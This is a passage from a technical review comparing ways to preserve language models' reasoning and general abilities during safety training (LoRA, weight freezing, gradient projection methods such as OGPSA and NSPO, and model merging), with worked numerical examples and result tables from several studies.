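Full SFT lowered Qwen's MATH-500 score by almost eleven points, while LoRA SFT lowered it by one. But jailbreaks almost never worked after full SFT and still worked 7.8% of the time after LoRA SFT, so LoRA may have done less damage partly because the model learned less from the safety training. This explanation is even more likely for DPO, since LoRA DPO caused hardly any loss in Qwen but left 29.4% of the jailbreaks working.

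The comparison is fairer for Llama because attack success was below half a percent with both LoRA and full SFT. The LoRA model still scored 13 points higher on MATH-500. Qwen with LoRA SFT was also safer than Qwen with full DPO and almost four points better at mathematics. So weaker safety training can't explain all of LoRA's advantage in this study. LoRA SFT also left all three models harder to jailbreak than full SFT with replay did. Mathematics scores were higher with LoRA SFT for Qwen and Llama and slightly lower for Mistral.

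Developers who keep finding new jailbreaks may have to repeat safety training. To simulate this, the researchers split 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained Qwen and Llama on each group in turn, using LoRA. Attack success fell to 14.55% for Qwen and 1.50% for Llama, and neither model lost more than a point on MMLU, MATH-500 or HumanEval. Both models had been safer when trained on all the jailbreaks at once. The researchers compared these rounds of LoRA SFT with rounds of full DPO, so they can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of the training method.

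A low-rank correction can also fail to teach refusal. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights less precisely. The model's average reasoning score went from 57.8 to 58.0, but its scores on three safety tests did not change, so the training had apparently changed the model very little. When they instead used refusals that the model had rewritten in its own words, QLoRA raised the safety average from 38.3 to 98.7, and the reasoning average was 59.2.

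### Freezing the weights that reasoning needs

LoRA does not select update directions based on how they affect old skills. Xie and colleagues describe a method called RPSA that protects reasoning more directly. During safety training, it freezes the weights most important to reasoning. It ranks the weights by the diagonal of the Fisher information, the same importance score that elastic weight consolidation uses to set its penalties.

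The earlier example with two weights shows how freezing can reduce the harm to algebra. The algebra loss had a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) and a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The safety step was (−0.1, 0.2), which raised the algebra loss by 0.62. If the developer freezes the first weight, the step becomes (0, 0.2). The gradient term rises from 0.10 to 0.16, because the change in the first weight had been reducing it. But the curvature term falls from 0.52 to 0.02, so the algebra loss rises by only 0.18. The step still makes 80% of the original progress on safety.

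This works well because each weight in the example has a separate effect. If algebra depended only on the sum of the two weights, both would get the same importance score. Freezing both would then block a change that raised one and lowered the other by the same amount, even though that change would not harm algebra. The developer also has to choose a cut-off for which weights to freeze. Moderately important weights just below it can still change, and many small losses from those changes can add up.

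Wei and colleagues froze almost half of a model's weights but couldn't preserve its refusals, so freezing may not preserve reasoning either. However, Zheng and colleagues preserved many more old facts by freezing the layers nearest the input, so freezing can help if the developer chooses the right part of the model.

### Removing the harmful part of a step

Gradient projection doesn't freeze any single weight. It removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the gradient of an old skill:

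g̃ = g_safe − ⟨g_safe, u⟩ · u

Here u is the old skill's gradient scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨g_safe, u⟩ is a dot product. In the example, the safety gradient is (1, −2), the algebra gradient already has a length of 1, and their dot product is −1. The projected gradient is therefore

(1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is (−0.16, 0.12), and its gradient term for algebra is exactly zero. The next table compares this step with the other two.

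| Step | Progress on safety | Gradient term | Curvature term | Total harm to algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| First weight frozen: (0, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Projected: (−0.16, 0.12) | 0.40 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

Projection keeps 80% of the ordinary step's progress on safety but more than doubles the harm to algebra. It moves the first weight further to cancel the gradient term, and algebra performance is extremely sensitive to that weight. With a much smaller learning rate, the curvature term would be negligible, and projection would do far less harm than the ordinary step.

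Projection keeps a fraction of the safety progress equal to 1 − cos², where cos is the cosine between the two gradients. That cosine was −0.45 in the example. The loss is usually smaller in a large model. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the attention heads with the strongest conflict in Llama had an average cosine of −0.26, so projection would keep 93% of the progress there.

### OGPSA step by step

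Sun, Zhang and colleagues call their version OGPSA, short for orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment. It protects several skills at once:

1. Choose a small set of examples for each skill. The main experiments used one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each set.
3. Scale the first gradient to a length of 1. Subtract from the second the part that lies along the first, then scale what remains. If almost nothing remains, discard it.
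4. Subtract from each safety gradient its parts along these directions, and use the result for the training step.
5. Recompute the directions at regular intervals, every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for SFT.

Recomputing an old skill's gradient matters because it changes as the weights move. In the two-weight example, one projected step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes algebra's gradient from (0.6, 0.8) to (−1.0, 0.81). Another step in the same direction would raise the algebra loss to first order, but projecting again with the new gradient would prevent that. If the steps were tiny and the gradient were recomputed before each one, the algebra loss would barely change, whatever its curvature.

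The researchers tested several intervals with DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. Higher scores are better in every column, and StrongReject measures safety.

| Directions recomputed | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.49 | 59.9 | 72.4 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.35 | 63.4 | 72.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.91 | 61.9 | 72.9 |
| Only at the start | 65.1 | 1.50 | 60.8 | 74.9 |
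| No projection | 63.6 | 1.57 | 63.2 | 73.4 |

Frequent updates helped on SimpleQA but not on IFEval or MMLU. The argument for the method doesn't explain why the projected models were safer, because to first order a projected step can't improve safety more than the full step. But with Llama-3.1-8B, projection during DPO lowered the same safety score.

Using a separate direction for each protected skill seemed to help a little. The IFEval score was 63.4% with two separate directions and 61.0% when the helpfulness and truthfulness examples were averaged into one gradient. But the score was 63.2% without projection, so projection had little IFEval loss to prevent in this experiment.

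The number of examples hardly mattered. The SimpleQA score was 3.37% with 50 examples per skill and 3.35% with 200. Fifty examples can't contain the facts that SimpleQA tests, so projection more likely preserved something general, such as the model's tendency to attempt an answer.

SFT with OGPSA took just under three hours, longer than plain SFT but shorter than SFT with replay. OGPSA also worked on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Plain SFT lowered the model's IFEval score from 22.6% to 17.2%, while SFT with OGPSA raised it to 23.8%. The two methods scored almost the same on StrongReject.

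### Projecting only when there is a conflict

OGPSA removes the part of a safety step that affects an old skill, even when that part would improve the skill. If the safety gradient in the example were (1, 2), a small enough ordinary step would also improve algebra. OGPSA would reduce the gradient to (−0.32, 0.24) and keep only about 3% of the progress on safety. Gradients are unlikely to agree this closely in a large model, but the projection gives up some safety progress whenever the two goals agree.

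Sun, Liu and colleagues avoid this in SAVeR² by projecting the safety gradient only when its dot product with the reasoning gradient is negative. They prove that this is the smallest change to the safety gradient that removes the first-order harm to reasoning.

When the conflict is severe, even the smallest change can remove much of the safety gradient. SAVeR² therefore scores each reasoning example by how much its gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, and keeps the examples with the lowest scores. This preserves more of the safety update, but it excludes the examples that the safety step would harm most, so the skills most at risk may get the least protection.

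### NSPO step by step

A projection can protect a model's activations instead of its loss. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, NSPO, for reinforcement learning.

Before training, NSPO runs 1,000 ordinary examples through the original model. They cover common sense, mathematics and code. For each weight matrix W, it records the activations that enter the matrix and puts them side by side as the columns of a large matrix K. If training changes W by Δ, the outputs for those inputs become

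(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

so they stay the same whenever ΔK is zero. The changes that satisfy this condition are those that respond only to input directions that ordinary text never uses, which Niu and colleagues call the null space.

To find these directions, they compute the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction in the input space, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the ordinary examples use that direction. They form a matrix Û from the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005. During training, they multiply the safety gradient for W by ÛÛᵀ, which removes the part of the gradient outside those directions.

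Suppose a matrix takes two numbers as input. Ordinary text produces inputs such as (3, 0) and (2, 0), and a harmful request produces (1, 2). The projection blocks any change to the weights for the first number. Training can then change the other weights by any amount, which can alter the output for the harmful request but not the outputs for ordinary text. This guarantee is stronger than OGPSA's because it doesn't depend on small steps. If it holds in every layer, and training changes nothing outside these matrices, the model's answers to the recorded examples can't change.

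### NSPO's results

Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 11,000 safety prompts, with a moderation model supplying the reward. The last three rows of the table give attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
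| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.7 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| ALERT | 3.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 |

With NSPO, mathematics and coding scores stayed within about a point of their starting values. The largest drop was Llama's three points on AlpacaEval. Safety-only DPO gave Llama a SORRY-Bench score similar to NSPO's, 14.8%, but cut its GSM8K score from 75.4% to 62.6%. Weak safety training alone therefore doesn't explain NSPO's small losses.

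Niu and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning without projection. With no KL penalty, the models became safe but lost a good deal of general ability. Adding a KL penalty preserved their ability but made them much less safe, as critics of such penalties would expect. NSPO, which uses projection and no KL penalty, did well on both safety and general ability. Each training step took 5% to 8% longer than with neither projection nor a penalty, but less time than with the penalty.

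These results have two important gaps. Niu and colleagues didn't test whether the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, and neither model had long reasoning training. Both models also refused most harmful requests on several of the safety tests before training began, so they may have had less to learn from the safety update than a typical reasoning model would.

### How far do the guarantees reach?

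Every projection protects only what its reference data covers. Niu and colleagues found that a mixture of common sense, mathematics and code preserved general ability better than any one alone. None of their general tests measured a skill in a language other than English. If Thai uses input directions that English mathematics and code rarely need, NSPO would leave those directions unprotected and push the safety update into them. It could then damage the model's Thai more than ordinary training would.

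OGPSA has a different weakness because it protects only the average loss on each reference set. If two skills in the same set have opposite gradients, those gradients cancel out, so a safety step can harm one of the skills without violating the constraint.

NSPO's guarantee is also approximate in practice. Thousands of varied tokens of ordinary text use nearly every input direction at least slightly, so few eigenvalues are exactly zero. The cut-off treats small ones as zero. Suppose an ordinary input in the earlier example were (3, 0.01) instead of (3, 0). Changing the weight for the second number by 5 would shift this input's output by 0.05 and the harmful request's output by 10. A shift of 0.05 may be harmless in one matrix, but a model has hundreds of matrices, and the shifts can build up from layer to layer.

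Niu and colleagues found that raising the cut-off gives the model more room to learn refusals but protects old skills less. They also found that increasing the reference set from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved more ability but made the model less safe, because more examples left fewer free directions. A reference set broad enough to cover every skill might therefore leave too little room to learn to refuse. This is a realistic concern because Ponkshe and colleagues found that mathematics prompts and harmful prompts have overlapping activations.

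The optimizer can break the guarantee too. Both OGPSA's and NSPO's proofs assume plain gradient descent, which moves the weights exactly along the projected gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the projected gradient (1.6, −1.2) would therefore produce the step (−0.1, 0.1), not (−0.16, 0.12). Its gradient term for algebra is

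0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02

so the projection no longer removes all the first-order harm. Adam also carries over part of its earlier steps, which may follow directions that OGPSA has since replaced. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and ignores the projection entirely.

Projecting each step after applying Adam and weight decay would fix this. For NSPO, a developer can also check the result by multiplying the total change in each matrix by the recorded activations. If the guarantee held during training, the product should be close to zero.

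## Can merging models restore what was lost?

Merging the safety-tuned model with the original can restore lost abilities because the original weights still contain them. But merging also undoes part of the safety training, and in some experiments the model loses much of its safety before it regains much of the lost ability.

### Keeping part of the change

The simplest kind of merging is weight interpolation. A developer keeps a copy of the model from before safety training and computes, for every weight,

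θ_merged = θ_before + λ · (θ_after − θ_before)

Merging with λ = 0 gives the original model, and λ = 1 gives the safety-trained one. If a weight was 0.50 before safety training and 0.54 afterwards, λ = 0.25 gives 0.51. The calculation requires no further training or data.

In a simple model, the safety gain is proportional to λ and the damage to old skills is proportional to λ², as it is when curvature causes all of the damage. At λ = 0.5, the merged model keeps half the safety gain and a quarter of the damage. At λ = 0.8, it keeps 80% of the gain and 64% of the damage.

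The damage falls less steeply if the safety update also conflicts with an old skill's gradient. In the earlier two-weight example, halving the step would cut the total harm to algebra from 0.62 to 0.18, leaving 29% of the damage instead of 25%.

### When half the change isn't half the safety

Safety need not grow in proportion to λ. Suppose the log-odds of refusing, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusing to the chance of complying, rises linearly with λ. If training raises the refusal rate on a plain harmful request from 10% to 99%, a model merged at λ = 0.5 refuses 77% of the time and keeps three-quarters of the gain. But if the original model refuses a jailbreak once in a million tries and the trained model refuses it 99% of the time, the merged model refuses it only 1% of the time, a loss that a developer who tested only plain requests would miss.

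The λ² rule can fail too, because curvature changes as the weights move. If the two models are far apart, the weights halfway between them can perform worse than either model.

### The founding study

In 2023, Lin and colleagues first posted their study of model averaging as a remedy for the alignment tax. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then on human preferences. In each round of preference training, the model generated 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best reply to each prompt, and the researchers trained the model on the chosen replies.

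As the reward rose over ten rounds, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

Lin and colleagues then averaged the weights from before and after preference training, trying many values of λ. They compared the results with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on weight changes, a penalty on output changes and a moving average of the weights. All of these methods reduced the loss of abilities but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off between abilities and reward than nearly all the others. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, it also beat a KL penalty at all three strengths tested. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

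The comparison is fairer than most because it covers several settings for each method. However, the reward covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a merged model could keep a high reward by being helpful even if it refused fewer harmful requests. Lin and colleagues didn't report attack success rates.

They recommend λ = 0.2, which they found reduced the tax without hurting alignment performance. By their formula, that keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training. In the log-odds example, a model merged with the same λ would refuse the plain harmful request only 30% of the time, so their default may be much too low for refusal training.

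### Why averaging might help

Lin and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified classifier that relies on many weak features. It might recognize a dog by its shape or its fur, and each feature sometimes fails. Two models trained on similar tasks may rely on different features. A model that averages them can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together.

If each model uses n features and they share n_o of them, averaging strengthens the signal for the right answer by a factor of

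√( 2n / (n + n_o) )

With ten features each and none in common, the factor is 1.41. It falls to 1.15 with five in common and to 1 with all ten in common, where averaging doesn't help. Averaging also doesn't help if the tasks have unrelated sets of answers.

The researchers argue that the layers nearest the input are most likely to benefit from averaging, since translation and conversation both need good representations of words. To test this, they divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the group nearest the input improved both the reward and the old skills. They saw the same pattern after DPO and another form of reinforcement learning.

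A simple trade-off between new training and old skills doesn't easily explain an improvement in both. But the improvement doesn't confirm the theory, which describes a one-layer classifier. Preference training may have changed the early layers in ways that didn't increase the reward, and undoing those changes could also help.

### A different ratio for each group of layers

Their improved method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each group of layers its own λ. The developer fixes the average, say at 0.2, and the three groups might then get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To find these values, the developer collects about 2,000 high-reward replies from the trained model and makes the merged model as likely as possible to produce them, which requires no examples of the old skills.

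Dividing the layers into six or nine groups raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra merging ratios overfitted the reward. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues tuned a separate ratio for every layer to protect reading comprehension, the model did poorly on common sense.

They also tested their method on two larger models, with an average λ of 0.2. In the table, the win rate is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons won against GPT-4.

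| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After merging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| After merging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, but none by more than 1.5 points, and none of these tests shows whether the models still refused harmful requests.

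### A sharp fall in safety

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged each pretrained model with the finished version its developer had released. They mainly used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. ToxiGen tests safety on hate speech, and higher is better in every column.

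| λ | MMLU-Pro | MATH, hardest problems | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 52.9 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (finished) | 39.8 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.5, the merged model did better on MMLU-Pro than either original but lost the whole safety gain. Even at λ = 0.9, where the mathematics and instruction-following scores barely changed, it lost almost two-thirds of that gain. At the same λ, Qwen2.5-7B's ToxiGen score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3.

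Every merged version of Qwen that Hu and colleagues tested scored slightly worse on ToxiGen than the pretrained model. These scores don't quite support their argument that a merged model is at least as safe as the pretrained one, which anyone can already download. The comparison also covers everything the developers did after pretraining, and a hate-speech score may not track refusals. Still, the results show that moving the finished weights slightly back toward the pretrained ones can make the model much less safe.

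Merging did reduce overconfidence, which accuracy scores don't measure. On MMLU-Pro, the typical gap between Gemma 3 12B's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.02 in the pretrained model to 0.53 in the finished one. Merging at λ = 0.5 lowered it to 0.27.

Raising λ above 1 doesn't strengthen a model's training. In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, the IFEval score fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2.

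### Combining a safe model with a reasoning model

A developer can also train safety and reasoning separately, starting from the same base model, and then add both sets of changes to it:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ_s · (θ_safe − θ_base) + λ_r · (θ_reason − θ_base)

This way, safety training is never applied to the reasoning model, but the two changes can still conflict when merged. Plain averaging sets both ratios to 0.5, so it also halves the reasoning change.

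*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of merging DeepSeek reasoning models with models trained on safety data from Bianchi and colleagues. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-14B. Ability is the average score on nine tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and attack success is the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Ability | Attack success |
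|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 76.6 | 20.0 | 27.3 | 65.1 | 6 |
| Reasoning model | 92.4 | 63.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 21 |
| Plain average | 80.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 61.1 | 10 |
| Task arithmetic | 81.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 68.1 | 9 |
| TIES | 70.0 | 6.7 | 30.8 | 62.6 | 56 |
| ReasonAny | 83.2 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 75.4 | 3 |

Task arithmetic multiplies each of the two weight changes by a chosen ratio, here 0.3, and adds them. TIES keeps only the largest changes and, where the models' changes would move a weight in opposite directions, uses the dominant direction. TIES produced a model that was far easier to attack than either parent. Plain averaging lowered attack success, but the merged model did worse than the safety model on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

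The ReasonAny method merges only selected weights. It calculates gradients from 100 reasoning examples and 100 safety examples. It takes the reasoning model's changes to the 5% of weights with the smallest gradients, because Yang and colleagues found that these restored reasoning better than the weights with the largest gradients. It takes the safety model's changes to the 5% with the largest gradients. It leaves out any weight on both lists and adds the remaining changes to the base model at full strength.

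ReasonAny nearly matched the reasoning model's average, but it still lost 17 points on AIME, or five problems. It lost 20 points there with Llama-3.1-8B and 27 with Qwen2.5-7B. ReasonAny used a λ of 1, while task arithmetic used 0.3, so ReasonAny's advantage may come partly from the settings.

Some of the paper's other figures look unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B, plain averaging with the safety model gave the same scores on four tests, to two decimal places, as plain averaging with a medical model. Two different merges are very unlikely to match that closely.

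Low attack success can also mean that a merged model no longer works. Another method, DARE, reduced attack success against Qwen2.5-7B to zero, but the merged model solved only 0.5% of school mathematics problems. Its replies were incoherent, so the harm classifier flagged none of them.

### Merging or mixing in six languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared merging with replay in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model on safety data and another on general data, then merged the two. They trained a third copy on a mixture containing 15% safety data. GPT-4 judged the models' replies in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The harm cut is the percentage fall in harmful replies from the starting model, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's general answers to the starting model's.

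| Model | Harm cut, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harm cut, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| Mixed data | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Plain average | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |

The SLERP merge beat the model trained on mixed data on both measures, after SFT and after DPO. But Aakanksha and colleagues tried several merging ratios and only one data mixture, which gave merging more chances to do well. After DPO, the safety-only model also beat the mixture on both measures, so there was no alignment tax for merging to remove. Compared with the safety-only model, the SLERP merge had a win rate three points higher but reduced harm by ten points less.

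Merging models trained separately on each language also worked better than training one model on all the languages together, improving general performance by up to 3.8% and reducing harmful replies by up to 6.6%. The test of general performance used open-ended requests, so it doesn't show how merging affected mathematics or coding in any of the languages.

### Merging after training on a user's task

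Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used interpolation mainly to preserve safety. They fine-tuned safety-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models for reasoning, medical advice, coding or tool use. They then merged each fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it started from, choosing λ on validation data.

Fine-tuning alone made every model less safe. Merging often brought attack success back close to its original level while maintaining or even improving performance on the new task. It also restored most of the instruction-following ability that Llama had lost. This is encouraging for reducing the alignment tax, because nobody chose λ to protect that skill. But the original weights were the safer ones in these experiments, whereas merging them back in after refusal training would make the model more compliant again.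 Farn and colleagues also tested only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

Other researchers restore safety by adding a "safety vector", the difference between an aligned model and a deliberately unsafe copy. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) object that this method requires making the unsafe copy first and gives little control over individual languages.

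### Shared ancestry and the choice of λ

Interpolation works only if corresponding weights do similar jobs in both models. Suppose the first unit in a small network responds to French, with weights (1, 0), and the second responds to code, with weights (0, 1). Another network has the same two units in the opposite order and works equally well. If the two networks are averaged, both units have weights (0.5, 0.5) and respond equally to French and code, so the merged network can't distinguish them.

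Models fine-tuned from the same ancestor usually avoid this problem because their units start out in the same places, but they can still drift too far apart to merge well. DeepSeek built its 7-billion-weight Qwen model from Qwen2.5-Math, which had already had a lot of extra mathematics training, and its 14-billion-weight model from ordinary Qwen2.5. This difference may be why several of the methods Yang and colleagues tested produced nonsense at the smaller size but not at the larger one.

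Even when the merged models are closely related, no single λ suits every skill. In Gemma 3 12B, the MMLU-Pro score peaked at a λ of about 0.4, where the IFEval score was only 41%. Fisher-weighted merging, described in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), gives more influence to the weights that matter most for safety. It uses the same kind of importance score as elastic weight consolidation and, like that method, depends on which examples are chosen.

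Trying another λ takes only a round of testing, so a developer can check many. The ToxiGen results suggest checking closely spaced values just below 1, with jailbreaks as well as plain requests. The chosen value then needs a fresh set of tests to check that its score wasn't luck.

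## Which mitigation works best when they are compared?

No mitigation has yet performed best in a fair comparison. Gradient projection did better than merging, LoRA and replay when one team tested all four on the same models and safety data. But that team had developed the projection method, reported more versions of it than of the other methods, and didn't test whether the models refused harmless requests.

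### What a fair comparison needs

Any remedy can preserve ability by weakening the safety training. Suppose plain safety training raises a model's safety score from 50 to 90 and lowers its ability score from 60 to 50. A remedy that scores 70 for safety and 55 for ability may be no better than stopping plain training halfway. To rule that out, researchers have to run each remedy at several strengths and compare ability at the same safety score.

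A fair comparison also requires the same tuning effort for each remedy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning was about two points more accurate at first. After changing only the learning rates, choosing each method's on validation data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%.

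A comparison of remedies has to account for computing time, because a developer could use the hours one remedy takes to try more settings for another. The tests also have to cover harmless requests and several abilities, since one remedy may protect mathematics while another protects instruction-following.

### Five ways to train the same two models

Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They compared plain training with merging, LoRA, replay of 10,000 general examples, and OGPSA, their own projection method. The table shows selected scores after SFT followed by DPO. StrongReject is the average safety score against two kinds of jailbreak, and WildChat is the share of toxic requests that the model refused. Higher is better in every column.

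| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | MMLU | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 56.6 | 15.8 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Plain | 99.9 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| Merging | 83.3 | 36.0 | 70.2 | 62.1 | 43.7 |
| LoRA | 99.9 | 80.8 | 61.2 | 16.8 | 26.3 |
| General data | 75.7 | 17.6 | 66.7 | 59.2 | 44.7 |
| Projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen, before | 44.8 | 16.0 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
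| Plain | 95.5 | 65.8 | 72.1 | 51.9 | 66.9 |
| Merging | 73.4 | 50.0 | 72.9 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 29.4 | 63.2 |
| General data | 73.2 | 35.2 | 70.9 | 56.9 | 74.9 |
| Projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

The comparison is clearest for Qwen, where the projected model scored within 2.2 points of the plainly trained one on all four of the study's safety tests. Weaker safety training therefore can't explain much of the difference in ability. Projection kept almost all of the IFEval score, while plain training lowered it by 12 points. Projection also halved the loss on AdvGLUE, but the MMLU score was 1.5 points lower than with plain training.

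Llama was less safe with projection than with plain training, refusing 45.8% of the toxic WildChat requests instead of 59.4%. Merging recovered 78% of the lost IFEval score, compared with 60% for projection, but it kept only 62% of the safety gain on StrongReject and 46% on WildChat. A developer who cared most about instruction-following might still prefer the merged model.

General data did worst on safety. Llama refused barely more WildChat requests than before training, and both models scored lower on MMLU than they did after plain training.

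In one further experiment, projection and plain SFT produced almost equally safe models. Sun and colleagues replaced the examples that projection uses to represent old skills with 200 school mathematics problems, then used projection while training Qwen with SFT alone. Compared with plain SFT, the model scored slightly higher on StrongReject (91.2 against 90.5) and WildChat (66.2 against 64.2), and one point lower on XSTest's harmful prompts. It also scored higher on IFEval (60.6% against 57.3%) and on SimpleQA, the factual test (3.4% against 0.8%). The mathematics problems contain none of SimpleQA's facts, so the higher SimpleQA score again suggests that projection preserved a general willingness to attempt an answer.

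### What the remedies cost in time

SFT on eight data-centre processors took:

| Training | Time | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 h 49 min | 4.0 million tokens |
| With general data | 4 h 05 min | 25.2 million tokens |
| With projection | 2 h 56 min | 4.4 million tokens |

Projection added 61% to the training time, while replaying general data added 125%. Projection uses hardly any extra text, and its added time comes mostly from computing gradients for the old skills. Using shorter or fewer general examples would have reduced replay's added time and might have diluted the safety training less. Sun and colleagues list comparisons at equal compute as future work.

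### Uneven tuning and missing tests

Sun and colleagues report results for projection with several reference sets, sample sizes and update intervals, scored on many of the same tests as the main comparison. They report only one version of each rival mitigation per training method, so projection had more chances to do well. A merge closer to the safety-trained weights, or LoRA at a lower learning rate, might have narrowed the gap.

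All four safety tests reward refusal, and the study left out XSTest's harmless prompts, so its results can't show which remedy causes the most over-refusal. The study also has no programming test, and its mathematics tests compare projection only with plain training.

The study includes one harder safety test, an attack on Qwen that searches automatically for jailbreak text. The attack succeeded 32% of the time after plain SFT and 26% after SFT with projection. For DPO, the rates were 54% without projection and 24% with it. Projection doesn't appear to have made Qwen more vulnerable to this attack, but the study didn't test the competing mitigations against it.

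### An average dominated by small numbers

The study sums up each method in one number, Avg. Gain. Recalculating it from the raw scores shows that it is the mean of ten relative changes:

Avg. Gain = mean of [ 100 · (score after − score before) / score before ]

For Qwen after SFT, the formula gives the published values of 33.91 for plain training and 39.06 for projection, a lead of 5.15 points.

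Dividing by the starting score gives tests with low starting scores enormous weight. Qwen started at 3.33% on SimpleQA and 73.50% on MMLU, so one point on SimpleQA counts as much as 22 points on MMLU. The lead breaks down like this:

| Test | Plain SFT | Projection | Contribution to projection's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.79 | 3.61 | +8.5 |
| WildChat | 64.20 | 57.60 | −4.1 |
| IFEval | 57.30 | 63.03 | +0.9 |
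| StrongReject | 90.48 | 87.37 | −0.7 |
| Other six tests together | – | – | +0.6 |

Without SimpleQA, plain SFT would lead by 46.2 to 42.5. And the test that decides the ranking may be measuring refusals more than knowledge.

SimpleQA matters just as much after SFT and DPO together. It accounts for 7.5 points of projection's 8.8-point lead for Qwen and more than all of its 13.2-point lead for Llama. OGPSA also leads GPM, an older projection method from continual learning research, by 6.4 points. SimpleQA adds 7.7 points to that lead, and the other results combined reduce it by 1.3.

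A badly damaged model can even get a higher Avg. Gain than a less damaged one. Llama trained with LoRA lost three-quarters of its IFEval score, while the merged model lost only five points, yet the LoRA model's Avg. Gain is 15.58 and the merged model's is 11.72. The LoRA model refused far more WildChat requests, and that one test added 41 points to its average. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores. The Qwen results in the first table are better evidence for projection than the average is.

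### The conflict over LoRA

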